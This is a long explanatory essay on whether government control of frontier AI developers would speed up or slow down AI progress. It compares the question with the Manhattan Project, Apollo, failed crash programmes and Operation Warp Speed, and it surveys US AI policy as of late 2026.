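# Would government control speed up or slow down frontier AI?

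## What counts as government control, and what pace would it change?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies build nearly all of them, and most of these frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. In recent years politicians, executives and researchers have argued over whether the US government should take charge of this work, either to stay ahead of China or to keep dangerous systems away from careless people. Much of the argument is about speed, and the two sides draw different lessons from history.

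People who expect government control to speed up frontier AI think of the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. The US Army took over the bomb program in 1942 and tested a weapon in July 1945. NASA put a crew on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy asked Congress for it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes a 2024 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. People who expect government control to slow AI down think of state programs that finish late and over budget. One example is NASA's heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, which Congress in 2010 wanted ready by the end of 2016 and which first flew in November 2022.

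Both camps can be right about their cases, because "control" covers arrangements that have little in common.

### Degrees of control

Government control is the power of the state to direct what a frontier developer builds and when. Some writers define it much more broadly. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government customers as early forms of nationalization, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. That may be right as a description of politics, but it is too broad for questions of speed, because few of the things he lists let an official decide what OpenAI trains next or when it starts.

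The weakest form of government control is the purchase contract. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A buyer chooses what it pays for and sets delivery dates, and large enough orders will lead a company to plan around the buyer's needs. But the company can refuse the work. Even a government that presses a reluctant supplier hard, as the Defense Department did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, may still have no say over the supplier's next model.

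The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put a priority rating on an order, which legally obliges the supplier to accept it and fill it before unrated orders. In April 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services placed a rated order with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, and the company delivered them by about the start of September. For AI, the obvious use is to move a project up the queue for chips, turbines and electrical equipment. A rating doesn't itself increase the supply, so the buyers who are passed over wait longer. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a larger use, based on the Act's provisions for controlling how materials and facilities reach the market. A president might try to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the AI companies would keep their owners. She adds that lawyers dispute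 whether this would be legal without approval from Congress or the courts.

Equity stakes often give the state little beyond a share in the company. In August 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and got no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A golden share gives the state more control. Kim's *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard* describes proposals for shares that would let governments veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk. The US government took a golden share in US Steel in 2025, when Nippon Steel bought the company. A veto can slow a project but not speed it up. Kalash wants any state holding in AI to be passive, with capped or suspended votes, and a stake on those terms would hardly change the pace.

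A government can also influence a company without having formal rights over it. In November 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, reinstated its chief executive eleven days after he had resigned. The government had no stake in the company, but President Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed the directors to take him back, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

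In a merged project run by contractors, the state itself sets the work, as it did in the Manhattan Project. The Army owned the sites and fixed the schedule, while DuPont ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford and the University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos. An AI version would put the chips, researchers and trade secrets of rival firms under one plan, though the staff could stay on company payrolls. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes such a "US National Project" as one of four courses that advanced AI might take, but leaves open how the government would bring the separate developers into it.

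The Tennessee Valley Authority is an American precedent for full government ownership, and Kim holds it up as a model for AI. In 1921 Henry Ford bid for the government's factories and dam at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River. Congress turned him down, and in 1933 it created the Authority, a federal corporation that still owns and runs dams and power plants. As the owner of an AI company, the government could appoint the managers, set pay and drop any product that earned money without serving its goal. But the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, and OpenAI alone was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn of 2026, according to CoinGape.

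Government ownership would probably do little to speed up a merged project, because the state would already control the chips, the people and the timetable. It could even slow the project down if it moved researchers onto civil-service salaries. The big change in pace comes earlier, when the state goes from holding shares in a developer to running its work.

### The inputs to progress

What the state would gain from that step depends on what makes AI systems improve. Developers train a model by running a huge number of calculations on examples and adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. The computing power for this, called compute, comes from data centers full of specialized chips. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Training uses only part of a developer's compute. Developers also need it for experiments to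 find out which changes help, and to run finished models for customers.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Since the two multiply, researchers speak of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the methods

A developer that triples its chips while its methods become three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute. The companies have used effective compute to decide when a model needs new safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, as of 2025, the threshold was a twofold increase at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. She also cites forecasts that by 2030 developers could train models with 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, not counting gains from better methods.

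Researchers develop better methods, but they need compute to test their ideas, so a laboratory that doubles its staff without adding chips will make less than twice as many discoveries. Models learn from data, meaning text and code, human judgments of a model's answers, and practice tasks with results that a computer can check.

AI itself is the newest input, since models now write much of the code and run some of the experiments that go into their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so the figure deserves some caution. If the trend is real, compute also supplies research labor, because chips can run AI systems that do the work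 of staff a developer would otherwise have to hire. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

The government has more influence over some of these inputs than others. It can provide money through contracts, obtain equipment through priority ratings, and pool resources that rival firms now hold separately by merging the firms. How much any of this helps depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when a project finishes. For example, extra chips won't make a project finish sooner if their data center has no electricity.

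### The private pace

Government control speeds up frontier AI only if capability advances faster than the private pace, the rate it would advance at if the companies carried on as they are. AI companies already improve their systems quickly, so a government project could make steady progress every year and still be a slowdown. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had almost no private pace to exceed. Nobody was building an atomic bomb for profit in 1942, and no company had a Moon rocket in 1961, so nearly all of what those programs achieved counted as a gain in speed.

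Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scores 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). In another analysis from that month, Epoch estimates that the best score has trended upward by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a national project six months behind the companies would score about 7 points lower, which is about two-fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. However, a 7-point gain does not correspond to any fixed amount of useful work.

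METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress more concretely. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, the length of task that models complete in 80% of attempts. If the horizon doubles every four months, a project delayed by a year misses three doublings, and its best model can handle tasks only an eighth as long as it could have without the delay.

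METR's measure has also reached its upper limit. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its March 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview already gave "at least 16 hours". The horizons therefore give a fair idea of the pace up to early 2026 but cannot show whether it has changed since.

Government already affects the pace of private development. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on federal review of powerful models before their release. A May draft had proposed a 90-day review period, but after industry objected, the signed order reduced it to 30 days, PPC Land reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). Some developers also paused parts of their training during 2026. So "as they are" describes a changing baseline, and any estimate of what a takeover would change becomes less reliable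 the further ahead it extends.

### Lead and safety margin

A project's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. Its safety margin is the time and work available to find and fix dangers before anyone builds or uses a system of a given capability. These are different quantities, though people often treat them as one.

Suppose that at the private pace the companies would finish a dangerous system in month 24 and release it at once, with the nearest rival due in month 27. A national project finishes the same system in month 18. If the rival keeps to its date, the lead has grown from three months to nine, and the project can do either of two things:

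- It tests and repairs the system for eight months and puts it to use in month 26, a margin of 26 months against the companies' 24.
- It puts the system to use in month 18, a margin of 18 months.

Eight months of work on the actual system may reveal more than a year of work on weaker ones, so the cautious version of the fast project gains more than the number of months suggests. But a rival that steals the model or responds with its own crash program (a state effort that accepts waste and high cost to finish sooner) might finish in month 20, which would erase most of the nine-month lead. If a slow national project finishes in month 30, the rival gets there first, and the margin depends on how careful the rival is.

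Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favor an international halt to frontier AI, rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both a national project and today's light regulation. They rate a national project as better than light regulation on misuse by outsiders, but worse on war and the entrenchment of bad regimes. These ratings are their own judgments, and the scale of low, middle and high is too coarse to show a gain or loss of a few months. They also list how to measure the US lead as an unsolved research question. This is a problem for any plan to use part of the lead for safety work, since the project would have to know how large its lead was.

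### US policy in December 2026

The US government has not taken over any frontier developer. Its main instrument is a voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding. Officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) again on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same day each company aims to have an independent board committee review its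 compliance. The companies are responsible for their own oversight under the accord, and no official gains the power to direct their work.

In October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz).

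Proposals for the US government to take shares in AI companies have gone further than proposals to nationalize them. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that leading AI companies should each give the public a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic. In late September Trump told TIME that he would not nationalize the frontier laboratories, but when asked about taking shares in them he said "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that by 1 December he was also considering a stake in Nvidia, though he had not raised it with the company and his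 Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued against it.

Open calls for nationalization come from outside the administration. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the state should use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without compensation. According to Futurism, Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory.

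Congress may take a different approach from January, when Democrats take over both chambers. The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats are promoting, would require developers to get permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before working on advanced systems (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a system of federal charters under which AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Both plans would give the government strong powers to refuse or delay AI projects and hardly any to speed them up. Trump can veto either one, and he told TIME (2026) that regulation can put companies out of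 business.

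## How did the Manhattan Project and Apollo finish so quickly?

The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, the office that ran the atomic bomb project, on 13 August 1942. Its scientists tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and three weeks later the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. Apollo took just over eight years, from President Kennedy's request to Congress on 25 May 1961 to the landing on 20 July 1969.

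Both programs cost a lot, though less than their reputation suggests. Deborah Stine compared them with federal energy research in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Her cost figures are in 2008 dollars:

| Program | Total cost | Average per year | Share of federal spending in peak year | Share of GDP in peak year |
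|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1975–80 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

From 1975 to 1980, US energy research received as much money a year as Apollo had, but it did not end the country's reliance on imported oil. So a large budget alone cannot explain why the Manhattan Project and Apollo finished so quickly.

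The Manhattan Project's monthly accounts show spending of $939 million in 1944, or 0.4% of that year's GDP, and only $281 million in 1946, so Stine's dating of the peak to 1946 looks like a mistake. Up to August 1945, the bomb cost about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, or about 0.6% of the $3.3 trillion cost of the American war effort.

The Manhattan Project's workforce grew from almost nothing to a peak of 125,310 people in June 1944. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by the end of the war, far more than the peak because turnover was so high. In an average month, 20% of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, quit or lost their jobs, as did 17% at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee.

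Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories. Oak Ridge received 63% of the money, while Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4%. Making the fissile material was the slow part, so the project's managers looked for ways to save time there.

### How the Manhattan Project saved time

A bomb needed either uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor can make from ordinary uranium. In 1942 nobody had more than tiny samples of either. The factories to produce them would require steel, copper, pumps and electrical equipment that other war programs also needed.

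In the summer of 1942 the Manhattan Project had a priority rating of AA-3, the same as most war construction. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took command on 17 September. Two days later he asked for the highest rating, AAA, from Donald Nelson, whose War Production Board rationed American industrial output. Nelson resisted. According to the Department of Energy, Groves had already written the letter for Nelson to sign, and told him that he would go to President Roosevelt. The project received formal authority to use the AAA rating on 26 September. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, later called the rating a turning point in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*.

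The Manhattan Project could use the AAA priority rating only for single orders that could not otherwise arrive in time, according to the official history of its priorities program (Manhattan District, 1947). The project as a whole stayed at AA-3 until March 1943 and did not reach AA-1 until July 1944. An ordinary rating also hid how important the work was. By March 1946, the project had used AAA on orders worth about $77 million, roughly 3.5% of its total cost.

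The AAA orders mattered because Groves's staff reserved that rating for items on the critical path. Early in 1943 the project needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80% of the company's orders already ranked above the project's AA-3 rating. An AAA rating moved the project to the front of the queue, and other programs had to wait. In the five months from October 1944, the bomb project accounted for 41% of all AAA orders by value, compared with 23% for the rest of the Army.

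When a priority rating would have done too much damage elsewhere, the staff looked for another supply. The giant magnets at Oak Ridge needed copper, but so did the makers of artillery shells, so the Army borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. In early 1944, Los Alamos wanted seventy machine tools that manufacturers could not deliver for four to six months. The Manhattan District found them at an aircraft plant on Long Island that was losing its Navy contracts. It stationed an officer there to stop other buyers from taking the tools and kept trucks ready to load them.

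The Manhattan Project also saved time by paying for several methods of making bomb fuel before anyone knew which would work. In May 1942 the government's scientific advisers had four candidates. Three separated uranium-235 from the heavier kind of uranium. Gaseous diffusion pushed uranium gas through barriers with millions of microscopic holes, centrifuges spun the gas, and the electromagnetic method bent beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets. The fourth made plutonium in a reactor. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's official history (Gosling, 2010), the advisers could not identify a front-runner, so they recommended pushing all four toward full production. In November the project dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept breaking, and went ahead with the others.

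Simple arithmetic shows the attraction. Suppose that each of three methods has an even chance of working by the deadline, and that their troubles are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them works is then

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5%

The price is three sets of factories instead of one.

The project's uranium enrichment plants ended up working as stages of a single process, which nobody had planned in 1942. The electromagnetic plant kept breaking down, and well into 1944 nobody could make a good enough barrier for gaseous diffusion. Groves then added thermal diffusion, a method that the Navy had been developing independently and that the project's advisers had passed over. He gave a contractor ninety days to get a plant with 2,142 columns running, when the Navy's had only 100. By early 1945 his deputy, Kenneth Nichols, was running the three kinds of plant together, with the thermal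 and gaseous plants feeding their output to the electromagnetic one.

Groves also let construction start before the designs were finished. A manufacturer with a new process would normally build a small pilot plant, learn from its faults and then design the full-sized factory. At Oak Ridge, builders broke ground for the electromagnetic plant on 18 February 1943, a month before the engineers settled its design. At Hanford, work began on the first reactor's cooling plant that August, ten weeks before the small test reactor at Oak Ridge first ran.

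Skipping a pilot plant led to a setback at the electromagnetic plant. In the autumn of 1943, rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnet coils, and Groves had to shut down the first unit. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant would probably have exposed the bad coils more cheaply, but designing, building and running one first would very likely have taken more than four months.

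Contractors will not quote a fixed price for a factory that has no finished design. Groves therefore used cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee. Work can start at once, and design changes do not require a new negotiation. The chemical company DuPont, which still resented accusations of profiteering in the First World War, built and ran the Hanford plant for a fee of one dollar. Its managers had warned that the odds of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low, and the contract put that risk on the government.

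Cost-plus contracts give a company little reason to save money, and the Manhattan Project cost far more than early estimates. One estimate put the cost at about $148 million up to 1944. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research, guessed $400 million when he sought Roosevelt's approval for a larger effort. The project ended up costing about $2 billion. Groves kept to his schedule as best he could and let the budget grow.

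Groves could act quickly because few people could stop him. His predecessor, Colonel James Marshall, had put off buying the Tennessee site to allow more study. Groves moved to buy it within two days of taking over. In October 1942 he gave the scientists in Chicago, who had spent months on rival reactor designs, a week to choose one, because he thought even a wrong decision was better than none. A small committee supervised him, and hardly anyone in Congress knew what the project was for. Congressional leaders still gave it what the Congressional Research Service describes as essentially a "blank check" in February 1944.

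Such authority sped up decisions, but some deadlines were still unrealistic. Groves ordered the first electromagnetic unit to be operating by 1 July 1943, but it was still failing in December.

### The plutonium gun

The project's worst technical surprise came in the summer of 1944. Los Alamos had planned to use the same bomb design for uranium and plutonium. A gun inside the bomb would fire one piece of the material into another. Together the pieces would exceed the critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction, and explode.

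The first plutonium made in a reactor reached the laboratory that spring. It contained plutonium-240, a variety that gives off neutrons. The neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had fully met, and the plutonium would melt without much of an explosion. No gun could fire fast enough to prevent this. On 17 July 1944 the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun. By then Hanford's first reactor was almost complete, and the site, which was costing hundreds of millions of dollars, would be useless for the war unless someone found another way to detonate plutonium.

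The only alternative to the gun design was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. A small group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had worked on the idea since 1943 as a low priority, and the mathematician John von Neumann had improved the theory on a visit late that year. According to the Department of Energy, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, reorganized Los Alamos around implosion within weeks of abandoning the gun, with one new division for the physics and another for the explosives. The department says the project approved a design in March 1945 and planned to test it on 4 July. The test took place on 16 July, one day short of a year after the laboratory abandoned the gun.

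Neddermeyer's work gave Los Alamos a starting point it would otherwise have lacked. The uranium gun was still on course, so the United States would probably have had one bomb by August 1945 even if implosion had failed. But Groves expected only one or two more gun-type bombs by the end of the year.

Hanford's first reactor started up in September 1944, ran for a few hours and then unexpectedly lost power until it shut down, because the reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. DuPont's engineers had built in many more fuel tubes than the scientists thought necessary, and some scientists had complained that this was too cautious. The operators filled the extra tubes, which raised the reactor's power enough to overcome the xenon. The project had skipped pilot plants to save months, but it was saved here because DuPont had spent time and money on a margin for error.

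Despite its speed, the project missed its original purpose of having the bomb before Germany did. In March 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and its bomb program turned out to have made little progress since the start of the war.

### Apollo

Apollo had more time and far more public scrutiny than the Manhattan Project, and NASA relied on different shortcuts. *Apollo by the Numbers* (Orloff, 2000) lists program budgets of $160 million in fiscal 1962, $617 million in 1963 and $2.3 billion in 1964. The budget peaked at just under $3 billion in 1966, three years before the landing, and was down to $2 billion by 1969. The Manhattan Project's monthly spending also peaked early, in August 1944, almost a year before the bomb test. Both programs spent most of their money on building things, which had to happen well before the end. The Saturn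 V rocket alone took about a third of Apollo's total budget.

NASA spent more than a year choosing one kind of Moon ship, rather than building several to see which worked. Flying straight to the Moon and back in a single large craft would have needed a rocket much bigger than the Saturn V. Assembling the craft in Earth orbit would have needed two Saturn V launches close together. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, argued for a third plan, lunar-orbit rendezvous. The main craft would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down, came back up and docked with it. Because only the lander had to carry fuel for the descent and the climb back, the mission would fit on one Saturn V.

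Critics of Houbolt's plan objected that nobody had ever joined two spacecraft in orbit, and that a failed docking near the Moon would kill the astronauts. Houbolt had little success with the committees, so in November 1961 he bypassed his superiors and wrote to NASA's associate administrator. Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket builders, accepted the plan in June 1962, and NASA announced it in July. *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's official history of the spacecraft, traces the debate (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979). NASA then practiced rendezvous and docking in Earth orbit during the Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966. The debate took much longer than Groves's one-week ultimatum, but it spared NASA a larger rocket or a second launch for every mission.

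In 1963 two NASA engineers put the chance of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade at about one in ten. George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, responded by ordering "all-up" testing, in which every stage and the spacecraft would fly working from the first launch. Von Braun's team had planned to fly the Saturn V's first stage with dummy stages on top, then add the working upper stages one at a time over later flights. According to *Stages to Saturn* (Bilstein, 1980), the order alarmed von Braun's engineers. Mueller reasoned that a successful flight with dummy stages would use up a rocket and several months without testing anything above the first stage.

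The first Saturn V flew in November 1967 and worked. The second, in April 1968, shook violently, and two of its engines shut down early. NASA traced the faults and put astronauts on the third, which took Apollo 8 around the Moon that December. NASA had fired the stages on the ground beforehand, which reduced the risk of testing them all together in flight.

By then three astronauts had died in the program. On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the Apollo 1 spacecraft when a fire broke out in the cabin. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as dangerous, because the rocket held no fuel. But the cabin held pure oxygen at more than normal air pressure, and a lot of material that burns fiercely in oxygen. The inner hatch opened inward, and the pressure from the fire held it shut. Investigators suspected an electrical fault but never proved what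 started the fire. They also found many failings in the spacecraft's design and workmanship. Apollo's program director, Samuel Phillips, had complained to the manufacturer about late and poor work more than a year before the fire.

NASA rebuilt the spacecraft with a hatch that opened outward within seconds, better-protected wiring and fewer flammable materials. It also added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. The first crew flew in October 1968, almost twenty months after the date planned for Apollo 1. The Moon landing probably slipped by less, because the Saturn V and the lander were also behind schedule and work on both continued while other engineers rebuilt the cabin.

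### Crash programs that failed

The bomb and the Moon landing are famous because they worked, so they are poor evidence of how often such programs succeed. A wider sample comes from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, Bush's wartime agency, which placed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities for research on radar, fuzes, medicines and other technologies. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) tracked patents by place and technology to see what followed from these contracts. Places with more wartime contracts produced more patents in the same fields, and had more high-technology firms and jobs, until at least the 1970s. This is good evidence that government research money can have lasting effects, even though wartime secrecy may have held back some later invention. It is weaker evidence about speed, because the study measures what happened after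 the war, not how quickly wartime projects finished.

Some crash programs used the same methods as Groves and still failed. In 1946 the Air Force began work on a nuclear-powered bomber that could have stayed in the air for days. The program paid two companies to develop rival engines in parallel and spent about $1 billion over fifteen years. One bomber carried a working reactor on test flights, but the reactor never powered it. Shielding the crew from radiation made any such aircraft extremely heavy, and officials kept changing their minds about what it should do and when it should fly. Long-range missiles and refueling in the air also removed much of the need for the bomber. Kennedy canceled the program in March 1961, two months before he asked for Apollo.

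Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, in response to the oil crises of the 1970s, to finance large plants that would make fuel from coal and oil shale. Its goal was 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Chemists had known how to make such fuel for decades. But the fuel had to compete with ordinary oil, and when the price of oil fell, the plants had no prospect of making a profit. The Congressional Research Service also blames environmental problems, poor administration and the Reagan administration's lack of support. The corporation closed in 1986, far short of its goal.

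The closest comparison for Apollo is the Soviet attempt to land on the Moon. The Soviet state owned all the design bureaus and factories, yet it didn't commit to a landing until 1964 and divided money and authority among rival chief designers. Like Apollo's Saturn V, its N1 rocket flew with all its stages live from the first launch. But to save time and money, the builders never test-fired the complete thirty-engine first stage on the ground. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and the government gave up.

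Large projects usually fall short of their plans. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) describes a database of more than 16,000 public and private projects. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% did so and also delivered the promised benefits. Information technology projects cost an average of 73% more than planned. Flyvbjerg advises planning slowly and then building fast, which is close to what NASA did with lunar-orbit rendezvous and the opposite of what Groves did at Oak Ridge.

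These figures measure projects against their own promises, so they do not establish whether government makes work faster or slower. The Manhattan Project would count as a failure in such a database, since it cost at least four times its early estimates and missed its first hoped-for date. The figures do show that a forecast for a new national project based only on the bomb and Apollo relies on two very unusual cases.

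### What the successes had in common

According to the Congressional Research Service, the bomb and Apollo programs both had a single clear goal and a government that was itself the customer, while energy research had neither. The history of the two programs also shows that the basic science was already known and that there was little private money in the field beforehand. The table applies these four conditions to the five programs.

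| Program | Known physics | Clear finish line | One customer | Little private money beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bomb in 1945 |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Landing in 1969 |
| Nuclear aircraft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Canceled in 1961 |
| Synthetic fuels | Yes | Partly | No | No | Closed in 1986 |
| Soviet Moon landing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Abandoned in the 1970s |

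"Known physics" needs some qualification for the bomb. Estimates of how much material it required doubled in 1942 and tripled in 1943, and Los Alamos did not confirm until July 1943 that splitting plutonium releases the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. But physicists already understood what they had to measure and roughly what the answers would be, so Groves could commit hundreds of millions of dollars to factories before the measurements were in.

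A clear goal made it easier to refuse work. Groves told his scientists not to pursue any question, however interesting, that did not bring the bomb closer. Energy research never had a single goal to judge work against. In 2009 a bill in Congress for a "New Manhattan Project" on energy listed seven goals, including cheap solar power, nuclear fusion and a way to make radioactive waste harmless. The House voted it down as an amendment, 256 to 172.

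The government was the only customer for both projects, so no one had to worry about whether the product would sell. The Army would take a bomb at almost any price, and a Moon lander did not have to be cheaper than a competitor's. Potential buyers of synthetic fuel, by contrast, could keep buying oil.

The Soviet Moon program met all four conditions and still failed, so meeting them doesn't guarantee success. Five programs, classified after their outcomes were known, are also too few to show how much each condition matters.

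The lack of private money matters most for judging what government control added, because there was hardly any private effort to outpace. The government had to persuade DuPont to join the bomb project. AI companies already spend heavily, so they can take many of the same shortcuts themselves. They can back three methods at once, start building before a design is final, test a whole system together and give one manager the power to decide. But they have no legal power to make suppliers fill their orders first, and they cannot borrow 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury.

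## How did Operation Warp Speed speed up vaccines without owning the companies?

Operation Warp Speed was the US government's program to speed up the development, manufacture and delivery of COVID-19 vaccines. The Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services announced it on 15 May 2020. They wanted 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech on 11 December and one from Moderna a week later. Both authorizations came less than a year after scientists in China published the virus's genetic code. A new vaccine typically takes ten years or longer, according to the security news site HSToday.

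Warp Speed is a closer precedent for AI than the atomic bomb or Apollo, because private companies were already doing the work. The government let them keep their laboratories, factories and trade secrets.

### Overlapping the steps

Vaccine makers normally finish one step before they pay for the next. They choose a design, test it on cells and animals, and then run three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 gives the vaccine to dozens or hundreds of people, to look for signs that it works and for common side effects. Phase 3 tests it on a much larger group, and the FDA then reviews the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that companies follow this order partly to limit their losses, since the later phases cost the most and each phase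 helps show whether the next will succeed.

In 2020 the companies ran many of these steps at the same time. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 began it before finishing phase 1. One company spent three weeks reviewing its phase 2 results before starting phase 3, when it would normally have spent six months. At least half of the companies began human trials before completing some of their animal studies. They relied on data from earlier vaccines of the same type, or ran the animal studies alongside the trials. But no company started phase 3 without first collecting safety data from a small group of people.

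The companies also started large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. Suppose a trial takes six months and getting a factory up to full output takes another six. Doing both at once saves six months, but if the vaccine fails, the company has paid for doses it must throw away.

### Taking over the risk

Warp Speed moved much of that risk to the government. Officials chose six vaccines that used three technologies, so that a flaw in one technology would not end the whole program. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce the virus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to recognize. Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the spike protein. The production deals in the table come from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

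| Company | Technology | Production deal | Price of first 100 million doses | Outcome in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | July 2020 | $1.95 billion | Authorized December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | August 2020 | $1.2 billion | Authorized December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | August 2020 | $1 billion | Authorized February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | October 2020 | $1.2 billion | Never authorized |
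| Novavax | Protein | July 2020 | $1.6 billion | Authorized July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | July 2020 | $1.8 billion | Never authorized |

Only the protein technology had already been used in licensed vaccines, according to GAO, and it was the last to produce a COVID-19 vaccine. A program that had backed only that technology would have had no vaccine to offer in 2020 or 2021.

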